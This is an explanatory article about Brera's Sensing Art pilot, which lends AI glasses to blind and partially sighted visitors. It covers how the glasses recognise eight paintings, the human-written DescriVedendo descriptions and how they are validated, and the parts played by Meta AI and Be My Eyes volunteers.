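# Sensing Art: AI glasses for blind and partially sighted visitors at Milan's Pinacoteca di Brera

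## What is Sensing Art, and whom is it for?

Sensing Art is a pilot project at the Pinacoteca di Brera, Milan's best-known picture gallery. Visitors who are blind or have low vision borrow AI glasses, stand in front of one of eight paintings and hear a description of it. The museum set up the project with Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and EssilorLuxottica, the Franco-Italian eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban. They presented it in Milan on 13 October 2026, when the public could already book visits.

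AI glasses have a camera, microphones and small speakers in the frame. They connect to a phone and to an AI assistant, which the wearer can question by voice. Visitors to Brera wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from a range that Meta and EssilorLuxottica develop together. The project depends on the camera. In September 2026 the two companies announced a third generation of Ray-Ban Meta and a slimmer audio model without a camera, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's news-agency report *EssilorLuxottica*. The audio model could play a description, but it could not identify the painting in front of the wearer.

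Audio description tells people who cannot see an image what is in it. In films and plays, the describer has to fit the words between lines of dialogue, and the dialogue carries much of the story. Someone describing a painting can speak for as long as the listener will tolerate, but the words alone have to convey how many figures there are, where each one stands, what they are doing and where the light falls. At Brera, people wrote the descriptions. The AI recognises the paintings but does not describe them, according to Perna (2026) in *Brera, al museo con gli occhiali che parlano*. The texts follow DescriVedendo, an Italian method of describing art for blind and partially sighted listeners, which the museum had used for ten years before the glasses arrived.

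### The launch and the partners

The presentation took place in the Biblioteca Braidense, the historic library in the same palace as the gallery. Il Giornale's *Occhiali smart e a Brera l’arte la “vedono” anche i ciechi* (2026) opens with Maxime Williams, a vice-president of Meta, exclaiming "Oh gosh" at the sight of the hall, then turns to the people who cannot see it.

The project's full Italian name is *Sensing Art – Capolavori oltre lo sguardo*, roughly "masterpieces beyond the gaze". Meta (2026) called it a pilot in an English announcement published on 14 October and subtitled "Discovering Masterpieces Beyond What Meets the Eye". The Italian press likewise mostly calls it a *sperimentazione*, or trial.

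Meta, the Pinacoteca and EssilorLuxottica devised and promoted the trial, according to Zazoom's *Alla Pinacoteca di Brera arrivano gli occhiali di Meta* (2026), which reproduces the opening of a report by the news site Open. Finestre sull'Arte's *At the Pinacoteca di Brera, art is experienced through smart glasses* instead lists the museum partner as "Grande Brera", the umbrella name for the Pinacoteca, the Braidense library and Palazzo Citterio, as Browne explains in *Storia, digitale e futuro in "Grande Brera"*. Angelo Crespi directs all three and spoke for the museum at the launch.

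Three organisations of and for blind people collaborated, but they seem to have contributed very unequally. The Associazione Nazionale Subvedenti (ANS), an association of people with low vision, made the largest visible contribution. It sponsors DescriVedendo, and its members worked with the museum's education department on the texts that visitors now hear.

The Fondazione Istituto dei Ciechi di Milano has worked with blind and partially sighted people since 1840. Its president, Rodolfo Masto, says in Creatori di Futuro's *Arte e inclusione sociale gli esempi virtuosi in Italia* that the foundation designs its aids so that people can explore a work of art, rather than making reproductions for their own sake. A foundation official describes his visit in the project's launch video. Milano Post's *A Brera l’arte si ascolta* (2026) identifies him only as Francesco.

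The third organisation is the Unione Italiana dei Ciechi e degli Ipovedenti (UICI), a national association of blind and partially sighted people. Il Giornale and Milano Post list it among the partners but don't describe what it did.

### Blindness, low vision and the figure of one in five

Low vision, or partial sight, is sight loss that glasses or surgery cannot correct but that leaves some usable sight. Italy's Law 138 of 2001 classifies sight loss by the sharpness of the better eye with the best available lens and by the width of the visual field. People are totally blind under the law if they see nothing, or can at most tell light from shadow or make out a moving hand. They are partially blind if their better eye has no more than one twentieth of normal sharpness. The mildest legal grade of low vision begins at three tenths of normal sharpness. A person with good central vision can still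 fall into any of these classes if their visual field is very narrow.

Visitors with different kinds of sight loss need different things from a description of a picture. Macular degeneration, a common disease of old age, destroys central vision. A person who has it may see the size of a canvas and its large areas of colour but be unable to make out any face they look at directly. Advanced glaucoma tends to leave only a small area of central vision, so a visitor can study one hand or head at a time but never see the whole composition at once. Many people with low vision can therefore see part of a picture and need a description to supply the rest. A person blind from birth needs the description to supply everything, and has no memory of seeing colour or perspective to help them understand it.

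The number of Italians in this position is much harder to establish than the launch coverage suggests. Open's report, excerpted by Zazoom, puts the share of the population with moderate or severe visual limitations at 18.6%. Il Giornale and Milano Post round this to almost one person in five, and neither names a source. In a country of about 59 million, 18.6% is about 11 million people.

The press figure of 11 million is far too high for blindness and low vision as the law defines them. The wording resembles the categories of the European Health Interview Survey, which Istat, the national statistics office, conducts in Italy. Respondents report whether they have difficulty seeing even with glasses or contact lenses, and those who answer "some difficulty" count as moderately limited. The figure probably comes from this survey, though the newspapers do not confirm it. If it does, most of the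 11 million have imperfect eyesight but can look at a painting unaided.

In *Occhiali intelligenti per le malattie della retina*, Lopes (2026) reported a much lower number from a congress of retina specialists in Florence in December 2026, where smart glasses were described as a possible clinical aid for about 1.5 million Italians. This is about a seventh of the press figure and closer to the group that Sensing Art addresses, but it is also a loose estimate of potential users, not a count of patients. The usual estimates put the number of blind people lower still, at a few hundred thousand. A public museum has reason to open its collection to a few hundred thousand people who cannot see it, so the case for the project does not depend on the "almost one in five" figure, which mainly exaggerates the potential audience for the glasses.

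### Why paintings are harder than sculpture

Most museums forbid visitors to touch anything. Ilaria Gentile, in a thesis at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, calls this prohibition the border between the work of art and the visitor. It matters little to sighted visitors, who can still see the work, but it leaves blind visitors with only what someone else chooses to tell them.

Museums can make sculpture accessible to blind visitors by letting them touch copies. Aldo Grassini and Daniela Bottegoni, who are both blind, founded the Omero Tactile Museum in Ancona in 1993. The Associated Press's *Italy gets creative as it works to make art accessible* (2026) shows blind visitors there running their hands over a life-size reproduction of the head of Michelangelo's *David* and a copy of his *Pietà*. A good cast has the same shape as the original, and shape is most of what a sculptor made. Visitors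 can therefore learn by touch, slowly and piece by piece, much of what a sighted person sees at a glance.

Lifting the ban on touching would do very little to make a painting accessible to blind visitors. A fingertip on a canvas can feel varnish, ridges of paint and the weave underneath, but none of these corresponds to a face or a table. The picture consists only of differences in colour and tone, and its depth is an illusion that works only on the eye. Mantegna's *Dead Christ*, one of the eight paintings in the project, is an extreme case. The body lies with its feet towards the viewer, so the painter has compressed everything between the soles, near the bottom edge, and the head, near the top. A sighted viewer instantly sees a man lying on a slab, but someone tracing the outline with a finger would find a short, broad and puzzling shape.

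A painting has to be translated into a tactile form before visitors can explore it by touch, and Brera has done this for a few works. The Pinacoteca di Brera's *Tactile bas-reliefs* page describes three handmade resin reliefs that visitors may handle, on stands in rooms 28, 36 and 38. Recorded descriptions from DescriVedendo accompany two of them. Descriptions are useful even alongside a relief, because visitors can feel where an arm is, but not that the sleeve is red or that the light comes from the left. The museum has little else to touch, and its *Accessibility* page states, as of August 2026, that it offers no touch tours for blind and partially sighted visitors.

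### The eight paintings and the terms of access

Punto Informatico's *Sensing Art, gli occhiali AI di Meta raccontano i capolavori di Brera* lists the works that the glasses recognise:

| Painting | Italian title | Painter |
|---|---|---|
| The Dead Christ and Three Mourners | *Cristo morto nel sepolcro e tre dolenti* | Andrea Mantegna |
| Madonna and Child with Saints, Angels and Federico da Montefeltro | *Madonna col Bambino e santi, angeli e Federico da Montefeltro* | Piero della Francesca |
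| The Marriage of the Virgin | *Sposalizio della Vergine* | Raphael |
| The Finding of the Body of Saint Mark | *Il ritrovamento del corpo di San Marco* | Tintoretto |
| Christ and the Samaritan Woman at the Well | *Cristo e la samaritana al pozzo* | Annibale Carracci |
| Supper at Emmaus | *Cena in Emmaus* | Caravaggio |
| Seated Porter with Basket, Eggs and Poultry | *Portarolo seduto con cesta a tracolla, uova e pollame* | Giacomo Ceruti |
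| The Kiss | *Il bacio* | Francesco Hayez |

Most of these are among the pictures that sighted tourists come to Brera to see. The Ceruti, a portrait of a street porter at rest, is the least famous. The selection follows the existing DescriVedendo tour. Crespi said the project started small because it needed texts for blind and partially sighted listeners, and ordinary catalogue entries were not suitable. The eight works are a small part of the museum's online collection, which has 684 records according to an older version of Pinacoteca di Brera's *DescriVedendo Brera* page. The same version places the Mantegna in room 6 and the Hayez in room 38, so visitors must walk a good distance to hear all eight descriptions.

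The museum began with ten pairs of glasses, which visitors have to book, so at most ten people can use the system at once. Crespi said at the launch that the visit is not yet one "in total autonomy" and that for now someone accompanies each person, which may lower the limit further.

Neither il Giornale nor Milano Post reports a charge for borrowing the glasses. Admission to Grande Brera costs 20 euros, but disabled visitors and their companions enter free, according to Wheelie Guides, an accessible-travel site that last checked these terms in March 2026. A blind visitor and a companion should therefore pay only for their travel.

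People who cannot get a booking, or who live far from Milan, can still use the DescriVedendo descriptions, which the museum publishes free on its website as text and audio. The museum also intends them for sighted visitors, as an exercise in slow looking. The advantage of borrowing the glasses is easier access to the recordings, since a camera identifies the painting and visitors don't have to search for the right track on a phone screen.

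Language is a firmer limit on who can use the guide. Just before the launch, the Pinacoteca di Brera still offered it only in Italian on its *DescriVedendo Brera* page and promised an English version soon, as it had on the older version of the page.

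## What happens during a visit, and what does the AI do?

A visitor who has booked Sensing Art stops in front of one of the eight paintings, touches the arm of the glasses and waits for the device to confirm which work is in view. A recorded description then begins. Milano Post describes the visit in five steps, and il Giornale's shorter report agrees with most of them. The glasses also give access to Meta AI, Meta's general AI assistant, and to sighted volunteers on a video call. Of these three sources, only the recording has been checked before the visitor hears it.

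### From one painting to the next

Ray-Ban Meta glasses weigh about 50 grams and have no screen, so they give the visitor information only through sound. A 12-megapixel wide-angle camera sits at one corner of the front. The right arm has a touch-sensitive strip, and each arm has a small speaker near the ear. The frame has little room for a battery or a processor, so the glasses rely on a nearby phone for much of their work and for their internet connection.

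The speakers leave the ears uncovered (open-ear audio). This matters more to blind visitors than to sighted ones, because they use footsteps, echoes and voices to judge how large a room is and who is standing nearby. Headphones would mask those sounds. According to Milano Post, visitors can also keep talking to their companions. However, a noisy tour group makes the description harder to hear.

Each painting has three recordings, according to newspaper reports. The first is what Brera calls a morphological description, a detailed account of what the painting shows and where each thing is. The second covers the work's history and the third the painter's life. The museum's web page on DescriVedendo mentions only a morphological description "followed by a brief art historical explanation", so the biographies may have been added later, or the newspapers may be counting a passage that used to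 belong to the second recording. Gianfranco Ferradini, a member of Lions Club International, read the Italian texts aloud for free, according to the museum.

Visitors can choose from 24 recordings, three for each of eight works. The morphological descriptions are long by design, so control over the pace is important. Visitors can use a phone to pause, resume or switch recordings. Francesco, the official from the Istituto dei Ciechi who appears in the launch video, said he had been able to listen "in autonomia, con i miei tempi" (on his own, and at his own speed).

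Short audio tracks then lead the visitor to the next work. The Mantegna is in room 6 and the Hayez in room 38. An older version of the Pinacoteca di Brera's page lists the works between them, with the Tintoretto in room 9, the Piero della Francesca and the Raphael in room 24, and the Caravaggio in room 28. Visitors cross only one room to get from the Piero to the Raphael, but they walk through much of the gallery to reach either from the Tintoretto.

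A recorded direction over that distance is correct only if the visitor starts from the expected spot and faces the expected way, and it can't include temporary obstacles, such as a school group sitting on the floor in the next doorway. Satellite positioning works badly inside a thick-walled palace, so the phone probably can't locate the visitor precisely. The newspapers don't explain what starts these tracks. The simplest design would play one when the description ends or when the visitor asks for it, assuming the visitor is still in front of the painting the camera last recognised.

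Visitors can call a volunteer through Be My Eyes if they get stuck, and can ask Meta AI about things the recordings leave out.

### Where the reports disagree

Punto Informatico reports that the glasses recognise the painting as soon as the visitor is in front of it and start the description automatically, and that the visitor doesn't need to handle a phone. But according to Milano Post, il Giornale and Perna's article, the visitor has to start the recognition.

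Most of the reports are probably right that the visitor starts recognition with a touch. Their agreement is weak evidence, since they came out within three days of one another and share so many phrases that they most likely draw on the same press material. But to recognise a painting unprompted, the glasses would have to keep the camera running for the whole visit, which would drain a small battery quickly. They might also start talking whenever the wearer happened to face one of the eight works from across a room. Punto Informatico's "automatically" makes sense if it refers to what happens after the touch, when the right recording plays without the visitor having to search for it.

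The reports also differ on whether visitors use a phone. Il Giornale writes that they listen "without using the smartphone". Milano Post writes in its main text that they don't have to hold one, but its list of steps includes pausing and changing recordings on a phone. These statements are compatible if visitors take out the phone only to pause or change a recording.

Taking out the phone is inconvenient for someone holding a white cane in one hand. Blind people operate touchscreens with a screen reader, a program that speaks the name of whatever is under the finger, and it works well only when the app's developers have labelled every button. It is unclear from the reports whether the museum lends the phone along with the glasses or visitors install the app on their own. Visitors who know their own phone's settings well would be better off using it, but somebody would have to pair it with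 the borrowed glasses at the desk.

Il Giornale and Perna both describe the visit as more autonomous, but each visitor still has a companion, as Crespi said at the launch. Francesco's remark was about listening, and it is easy to believe because nobody had to read to him or wait for him to finish. The museum presumably still wants a second person there to help visitors find the next painting, avoid the bench in the middle of the room and stand where the camera can see the canvas. Crespi expects rapid progress in AI to bring "surprising results" very soon, but better recognition of paintings would not help visitors avoid the bench.

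### What the Grande Brera app does

Il Giornale says the Grande Brera app, the museum's free phone guide, helps make the visit independent. The app predates the pilot. Its app-store entry lists an audio guide, themed routes and an interactive map, all in Italian and English, as well as "visual artwork recognition". The user points the phone's camera at a work, and the app opens information about it.

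The museum therefore had software that could recognise its pictures before any visitor put on the glasses. The launch reports do not name the program that identifies the eight paintings, and the app-store entry does not mention glasses. The app may identify them, which would be a natural reuse of the software, with the camera in the glasses replacing the one in the phone. Or Meta may have supplied a separate program and left the app to store the recordings and show the pause button.

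In either case, the technique was not new. *New app invites art lovers to 'build a playlist across museums'* (McGivern, 2017) described Smartify, a free British app that identified works of art through a phone camera and already had more than 30 partner museums. Fans called it "Shazam for art", after the app that identifies a song from a short clip. Brera has moved the camera from the phone to a pair of glasses. A blind visitor using a phone has to hold it up and guess where it is pointing, while the glasses point roughly where the visitor is facing and leave the hands free.

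### How a camera tells eight paintings apart

The partners have not described their method in the launch coverage, but systems of this kind usually work as follows. Before visitors arrive, staff photograph each painting, preferably several times, from different positions and in different light. A neural network, a program that has learned from a very large number of example images, turns each photograph into a fixed-length list of numbers, typically several hundred. Because of this training, two photographs of the same thing produce similar lists even if one is darker or slightly crooked. The system stores the lists for the eight paintings as references.

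When a visitor touches the glasses, the camera takes a picture and the same network turns it into a list. The software compares this list with every reference and finds the closest. If the lists have first been scaled to the same length, so that the squares of their numbers add up to 1, the comparison is simple arithmetic. For a photograph *p* and a reference *r* with three numbers each, the similarity is

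*s* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + *p*₃*r*₃

A score of 1 means the two lists are identical, and lower scores mean they have less in common. The software accepts the closest reference only if its score reaches a fixed threshold. Otherwise, it should report that it cannot identify the work.

An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold is necessary. Suppose each list has only three numbers, the reference for Mantegna's *Dead Christ* is (0.80, 0.60, 0.00), the reference for Hayez's *The Kiss* is (0.00, 0.60, 0.80), and the threshold is 0.90. The other six references score lower than the Mantegna, so we can ignore them. The visitor takes three photographs: a good one of the Mantegna, one of the Mantegna with a lamp reflected in the varnish, and one of a ninth painting, Giovanni Bellini's *Pietà*. Like the Mantegna, the Bellini hangs at Brera and shows the dead Christ with mourners, but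 it is not on the tour.

| Photograph (all numbers invented) | List | Similarity to the Mantegna | Similarity to the Hayez | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantegna, clear view | 0.76, 0.64, 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.47 | Accept: play the Mantegna recording |
| Mantegna, with glare | 0.60, 0.60, 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.78 | Reject: ask the visitor to try again |
| Bellini's *Pietà* | 0.64, 0.48, 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 | Reject: not one of the eight |

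For the clear photograph, the sum is 0.76 × 0.80 + 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.11 × 0.00, or 0.99. For the Bellini, it is 0.64 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.00, or 0.80. The Mantegna is still the closest reference to the Bellini, because one of the references always has to be closest. Without a threshold, the software would play the Mantegna recording, and a blind visitor standing in front of Bellini's Christ, held upright by his mother and Saint John, would hear about a body lying with its feet towards the viewer.

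The software rejects the glare photograph even though it shows the right painting. Lowering the threshold to 0.82 would let it through and still keep the Bellini out, but at 0.78 both would pass. With real photographs, the scores for right and wrong paintings usually overlap somewhat, so no threshold prevents both kinds of error. Wrong acceptances are worse for the visitor than wrong rejections, which only require another touch and a few seconds. After a wrong acceptance, the visitor hears several minutes of careful, fluent description of a different painting and, being blind or partially sighted, is less able to notice the mistake. A museum with blind visitors should therefore set the threshold high and accept more failed attempts.

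Developers can add a second test, used in older recognition programs, that looks for small distinctive patches, such as the corner of a fold or the edge of a halo. It checks whether the patches in the photograph are arranged like those in the reference, allowing for the angle of view. This works particularly well for paintings because they are flat and don't change. Even if Bellini and Mantegna painted the same subject, hardly any patches of one canvas would match the other.

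None of this needs a powerful computer. A list of 512 numbers takes about two kilobytes, so references for all 684 works in the museum's online collection would take roughly a megabyte and a half, less than one photo from a good phone. ItalyGuides' *The wonders of Italy on your Phone* advertises apps for the Vatican Museums and the Uffizi that recognise a framed work without an internet connection. Brera's system could in principle do the same and keep the pictures it uses for recognition on the phone, but it is unclear from the launch reports whether it does.

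It is also unclear what Crespi meant when he said that the most complex challenge had been to "educate the artificial intelligence", and that he wanted it to get to "know all our paintings". Teaching an ordinary image recogniser a new painting takes a few photographs and perhaps an afternoon. The texts take far longer, and he went on to talk about those, so he may have meant them. The museum may also have given the texts to Meta AI so that the assistant could draw on them in its answers, but Crespi's reported words don't make this clear.

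### Why aiming is difficult

Identifying eight well-known pictures is close to a solved problem when the photograph is good. In the gallery, the weak point is likely to be the photograph, because someone who cannot see the painting can't tell that half of it is out of shot and step back, as a sighted person looking at a phone screen would.

The paintings differ greatly in size. *Toccare l'arte*, a thesis about exploring art by touch held in the archive of Milan's Politecnico, lists the Mantegna at 68 by 81 centimetres, the Hayez at 112 by 88 and the Ceruti at 130 by 95. Tintoretto's canvas is about four metres across. If, for illustration, the camera's view is 70 degrees wide and somewhat taller than that, it covers about 2.8 metres of wall from two metres away. The Mantegna then fills around a twentieth of the image, and the rest is wall, frame and whatever hangs alongside. The Tintoretto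 is too wide to fit at that distance, so the visitor would have to stand almost three metres back to capture its whole width, and would still have to aim the camera at the right height.

Height is a separate difficulty with the Tintoretto. The picture originally hung four metres up, and viewers had to raise their eyes and their whole head to follow the arches, "even more than now", according to its caption in the Pinacoteca di Brera's *didascalie per grandi e piccoli* (2025), a set of labels for adults and children. Sighted visitors tilt their heads back without thinking, but a visitor who can't see the arches has no reason to look up, so the head and the camera stay level.

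A wide-angle lens lets visitors aim less precisely, because a painting can be well off centre and still be in the image. But the image may also include nearby paintings. From the middle of room 24, depending on where the visitor turns, the camera could capture parts of both the Piero and the Raphael. Both are on the software's list, so it would have to choose between them. A reasonable rule would be to favour whichever appears larger and closer to the centre.

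The room can also make an attempt fail. Lamps and windows leave bright patches on the varnish, but these shift as the visitor moves, so another attempt may work after one step to the side. People also stand in front of famous pictures. If a visitor steps forward to get past them, a small painting fills a useful amount of the camera's view, but the edges of a large one are cut off. Stepping forward may also set off the museum's proximity alarm.

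The kind of sight loss also affects where the camera points. Someone with advanced glaucoma who has kept a small area of central vision can probably find a frame and face it. Many people with macular degeneration have learned to look slightly past an object to see it with the healthy edge of the retina. If they do this by turning their head, the camera turns away from the object too. A person who has never seen may face a voice or the companion instead of the wall.

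Software could give spoken corrections such as "step back" or "turn a little to the left", as some camera apps for blind users already do. The accounts of Sensing Art mention only the confirmation that follows a successful match. They don't specify what the visitor hears after a failed match, or whether the confirmation is a tone or the spoken title of the work. A spoken title would be much better, because the visitor or the companion could catch a mistake before the description starts.

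### What outside apps can do with the glasses

Meta controls the software on the glasses, so a museum can use the camera only in ways that Meta permits. For the first two years, outside developers had almost no access. In September 2025 Meta announced the Wearables Device Access Toolkit, which lets a phone app receive pictures and video from the glasses with the owner's permission.

The app runs on the phone, and none of the outside developer's code runs on the glasses. According to Meta's developer documents for the first version, the glasses send video to the phone over Bluetooth, at a resolution well below what the camera can record. An app can also request a still photograph. For sound, the glasses work as a Bluetooth headset, so an app can play descriptions through them and use their microphones. Meta did not open its own assistant, Meta AI, to outside apps in that version, so an app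 could not add a command to "Hey Meta", the phrase that activates the assistant.

Most of the visit at Brera would fit within these rules. A museum app on the phone could request a photograph, compare it with its references and play one of its recordings. The touch on the arm of the glasses is harder to explain, since the early toolkit gave outside apps little control over the touch strip. The app may use the tap that normally starts or pauses music, because whichever app is playing audio receives that command, as it would from any Bluetooth headset. It could then treat the tap as a request to look at the wall. Meta is also a partner in the project and may have given the museum more access than other developers get.

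Il Giornale, Milano Post and Punto Informatico do not make clear which of these arrangements Brera uses. They do not name the program that recognises the paintings or say whether it runs on the phone or on a server. They also give no threshold, no rate of wrong or failed matches, and no figure for the time between the touch and the first words. The partners could easily measure the last two, which would be a better guide to the quality of the visit than anything in the launch coverage. Where the pictures go after the camera takes them depends on the same missing details, and matters for privacy as well as engineering.

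### Who produces the words, and who can check them

The recordings, Meta AI and Be My Eyes are quite different in how far a visitor can trust them, although the newspapers describe them as parts of one experience.

| Help | Who produces the words | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded description | The museum's education department and ANS, in advance | Volunteer validators before release; afterwards anyone, because the museum publishes the texts |
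| Answer from Meta AI | An AI model, at the moment of asking | Nobody beforehand; afterwards a sighted companion or a member of staff, if the visitor repeats the answer to them |
| Be My Eyes call | A sighted volunteer, live | Nobody beforehand; the visitor can question the volunteer, and a companion can correct them |

Because the recordings are made before the visit, the AI can only make a mistake in choosing which one to play. This is a modest job for an AI system in 2026, and that limited role makes it dependable. Every visitor to the same painting hears the same words, and the museum can correct any mistake in them once for everybody.

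Meta AI composes a new answer to every question. The microphones pick up the visitor's question, and if it concerns something in view, the camera can take a picture to go with it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, then writes a reply that a synthetic voice reads out. Il Giornale mentions only questions about context, while Milano Post says visitors can also ask for more about the work or for information about their surroundings. More can go wrong when the answer depends on the picture. The model almost certainly has the general knowledge to answer when Hayez lived, but to describe what the woman in *The Kiss* is doing with her left hand, it has to interpret the image and may invent a detail.

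Such a mistake is difficult to catch for two reasons. The glasses' speakers sit close to the wearer's ears, so a companion standing a metre away may hear little of the reply. The reply also comes through the same speakers as the certified recording, perhaps seconds after it, and sounds just as assured. The voices presumably differ, since one is Ferradini's and the other is a machine's. A short announcement that an answer comes from AI would still help, because few first-time visitors are likely to know that an editor has checked only the recording.

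Be My Eyes connects blind users with sighted volunteers by live video. The service began in Denmark in 2015 as a phone app. When a user places a call, the app alerts volunteers who speak the same language, and the first to accept sees video from the user's camera and talks to them. Volunteers typically help with tasks such as reading a label, finding a dropped key or checking the date on a carton of milk. On the glasses, the user starts the call by voice, and the volunteer sees the view from the glasses' camera. The visitor does not have to hold up a phone and can aim the camera by turning their head when the volunteer asks.

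At Brera the calls are mainly for getting around. Il Giornale writes that visitors can ask "volunteers and operators" for help moving through the rooms, while Milano Post's list of steps mentions only a sighted volunteer. The operators may be museum staff, since Be My Eyes also lets organisations answer calls with their own trained people. That would make a considerable difference, because an employee would know that the route from room 28 to room 38 is not a straight line, while a volunteer at home has to work it out from signs as they come into view. Neither can see the visitor's feet, and the video reaches them with a slight delay, so the visitor still needs a cane, a guide dog or an arm to hold.

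A volunteer can also describe a painting if asked. The description would be an amateur's, probably much shorter than the recording and possibly wrong about the subject. But a volunteer can say "I'm not sure, could you move closer?", and the visitor can hear the hesitation. More simply, the volunteer can read the wall label and confirm that the glasses have picked the right work.

For now, a sighted companion can check without a call whether the AI has recognised the right painting, by listening to the title, and can move the visitor a step to the left if it hasn't. Early visits in the pilot may therefore go more smoothly than they would for someone using the glasses alone. The museum would need to record how often companions step in to know how much difference they make.

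## Who wrote the descriptions, and how?

The museum's education department and ANS wrote the descriptions together, following DescriVedendo, which Marco Boneschi conceived as a research project. The name combines the Italian words for "describing" and "seeing".

### Drafts, validators and the certificate

The method's guidelines list ten points for an effective description (*10 punti per realizzare una descrizione efficace*). Bartolini (2021), in *Diversity in museums*, compared the list with five other guides to museum audio description: two American, two British and one from a European project. She classed the Italian list and the two American guides as practice-based and the other three as research-based. Design for All's *DescriVedendo*, a short profile of the method, calls the approach "scientifically studied". The two labels may be compatible, because the team tests its texts on readers.

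Each description goes through several drafts, according to the Pinacoteca di Brera. Volunteer validators evaluate every draft, and the text receives its certificate only when it meets set standards of accuracy and clarity. An older version of the museum's page invited people to sign up as validators on the method's website, so the role does not seem to require training or sight loss.

*Descrivedendo* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of Trieste, reproduces the instructions and the questionnaire. Volunteers first learn that the text concentrates on figures and shapes, and that museum experts will add the history and meaning later. They then read the description and try to imagine the work without looking up a picture of it. They can display the image and answer the questions only after this step.

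In the first question, volunteers compare the real work with the one they imagined. They can choose an answer from "very similar" to "very different", or say that they could not form an image at all. They then rate the text's length, the flow of its sentences, the precision of its terms, how easy the language is to understand, and how well the words call up images, each from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 5 (completely satisfactory).

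The test is much more useful if people imagine the work before they see it, because someone who already knows the painting will read the right meaning into a vague sentence. When volunteers then see the painting, they will notice where it differs from what they pictured from the words alone. If several of them pictured the same disciple on the wrong side of the table, the writers know which phrase to change.

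However, only people with enough sight to see the image on the screen can answer the first question. Agrotoday, in an article about a DescriVedendo tour in Naples, reports that the people who will use the texts assess them before release, so blind volunteers presumably take part too. They can judge whether a text is clear or too long, but they can't check it against the image. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from people who can use their experience of seeing to picture what a text describes. A description could satisfy them and still puzzle a listener who was born blind. The volunteers in the slides also read at their own speed, while visitors to Brera listen standing up.

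The museum's page does not give the score a text must reach. The certificate also appears to come from the team behind the method, which helps write the texts, so it is closer to an in-house quality check than an outside audit.

The certificate covers less of the visit than the launch reports imply. In the museum's documents for the Caravaggio and the Ceruti, it applies only to the morphological description, not to the history or the biography. The validators' instructions also leave the history to museum experts. If the other six paintings follow the same pattern, validators have tested eight of the 24 recordings.

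### The *Supper at Emmaus* in words

Pinacoteca di Brera's *La cena in Emmaus del Caravaggio* contains all three texts for one painting. The description first identifies the work as a horizontal oil painting on canvas, 175 centimetres wide and 141 high, with practically life-size figures. The listener can then imagine an empty rectangle about as wide as an adult's outstretched arms. They can also judge sizes in the picture against their own body, since a painted hand is about as big as theirs.

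The description then summarises the scene. Jesus and two disciples sit around a table, with an innkeeper and a servant standing just behind. The inn is in darkness, and the lit figures and the table fill the lower part of the canvas, mostly towards the right. A sighted visitor sees this much at a glance. Without the summary, a listener would have to remember each detail, such as a jug or a sleeve, before knowing where it belonged in the scene.

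The text then describes the viewpoint: we see the scene from the front and close up, with everyone visible from the waist up. This tells the listener where to stand in the imagined room and that there are no legs or feet to picture. It is particularly useful to someone who has never seen, because they can feel a person's back as well as their front, but a painting shows only the side facing the painter.

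Next, the text asks the listener to divide the canvas into nine equal sectors, in three columns and three rows, with the numbers of a telephone keypad. Blind people know this layout well by touch, and on most phones with physical keys the 5 has a small raised mark. The text still recites the order row by row, which is sensible, because the number pad of a computer keyboard has 7, 8 and 9 at the top. On this canvas each sector measures about 58 by 47 centimetres. The description fills them as follows:

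| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1: not mentioned | 2: innkeeper | 3: servant |
| Centre | 4: disciple with his back to us | 5: Jesus, innkeeper | 6: disciple in profile, servant |
| Bottom | 7: table, disciple with his back to us | 8: table | 9: table, disciple in profile |

The detailed account starts with the table in the bottom row, which is covered with a carpet and a white cloth. From left to right, it holds a loaf, a ceramic plate of leafy vegetables with a broken loaf behind it, an empty pewter plate, and a jug that partly hides a glass of red wine. The writers can then describe where people sit around the table, with one disciple on the near side and another at the short end.

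The people come in order of distance, nearest first. The disciple on the near side has his back to us and stretches his arms towards Jesus. The other, in profile, wrinkles his forehead and grips the edges of the table as if to get up. Jesus sits facing us on the far side, a little to the left, with a pale face lit from one side and his right hand raised to bless the bread. The innkeeper stands behind him with a thumb tucked into his belt. The old servant comes last, holding a plate of meat, and is the only one not looking at Jesus.

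This order conveys depth, which the grid does not. Jesus and the innkeeper are both in sector 5, so a listener could not tell from the numbers alone which of them is in front. The text never mentions sector 1, so the listener has to work out from the summary that the top left corner is dark and empty.

In one description, a warm light falls on the whole scene from an unseen source "at ten o'clock". The phrase is short and familiar, because many blind people use the clock face to find food on a plate or follow directions. But in walking directions the clock lies flat with twelve straight ahead, so ten o'clock is in front and to the left. Here the clock hangs upright on the wall, and the light comes from the upper left. A listener who pictures the flat clock will put the light source in the wrong place. The later description of Ceruti's porter avoids this problem by placing the light high up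 and slightly to the right.

One sentence covers the colours, which are all browns and earth tones, and the Gospel story comes last. Two disciples meet a stranger on the road to Emmaus a few days after the crucifixion, stop with him at an inn, and recognise him as he blesses and breaks the bread. The story explains the gestures the listener has just heard described. Putting it last only partly withholds it, because the text identifies Jesus and the disciples from the summary onward, and a listener who knows the Gospel will already have recognised the story.

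The art-historical text for the same painting compares it with an earlier *Supper at Emmaus* in London, where Christ is a beardless youth at a lavishly laid table. It tentatively attributes the second version's darker mood to Caravaggio's troubles after 29 May 1606, when a man died in a brawl and the painter fled Rome, accused of murder. He painted the Brera picture while hiding at Zagarolo and sold it to pay for his escape to Naples. The Patrizi family kept it in Rome until the Italian state bought it for Brera in 1939.

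The museum has good reason to play the morphological description first, because a listener can follow the comparison with London only if they already have the Brera table in mind. But the art-historical text also includes details that a sighted visitor can look for on the canvas and that the morphological description leaves out. It mentions quick brushstrokes that leave patches of the underlying ground visible, and lines that Caravaggio scratched into the ground while it was fresh.

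### How long the recordings take

The table gives approximate word counts for the two paintings. The times are based on reading aloud at 140 words a minute, an unhurried pace for Italian.

| Text | Caravaggio | Ceruti |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological description | 850 words, 6 minutes | 975 words, 7 minutes |
| Art history | 490 words, 3½ minutes | 265 words, 2 minutes |
| Biography | 235 words, 1½ minutes | 230 words, 1½ minutes |
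| All three | 1,575 words, 11 minutes | 1,470 words, 10½ minutes |

If these two are typical, the eight descriptions together last a little over 50 minutes, and all 24 recordings just under an hour and a half. Walking between rooms, aiming the camera and asking questions take additional time. This estimate is based on only two texts, and the number of figures in a painting doesn't reliably predict the length of its text. The description of Ceruti's one seated boy has more words than that of Caravaggio's five people at supper.

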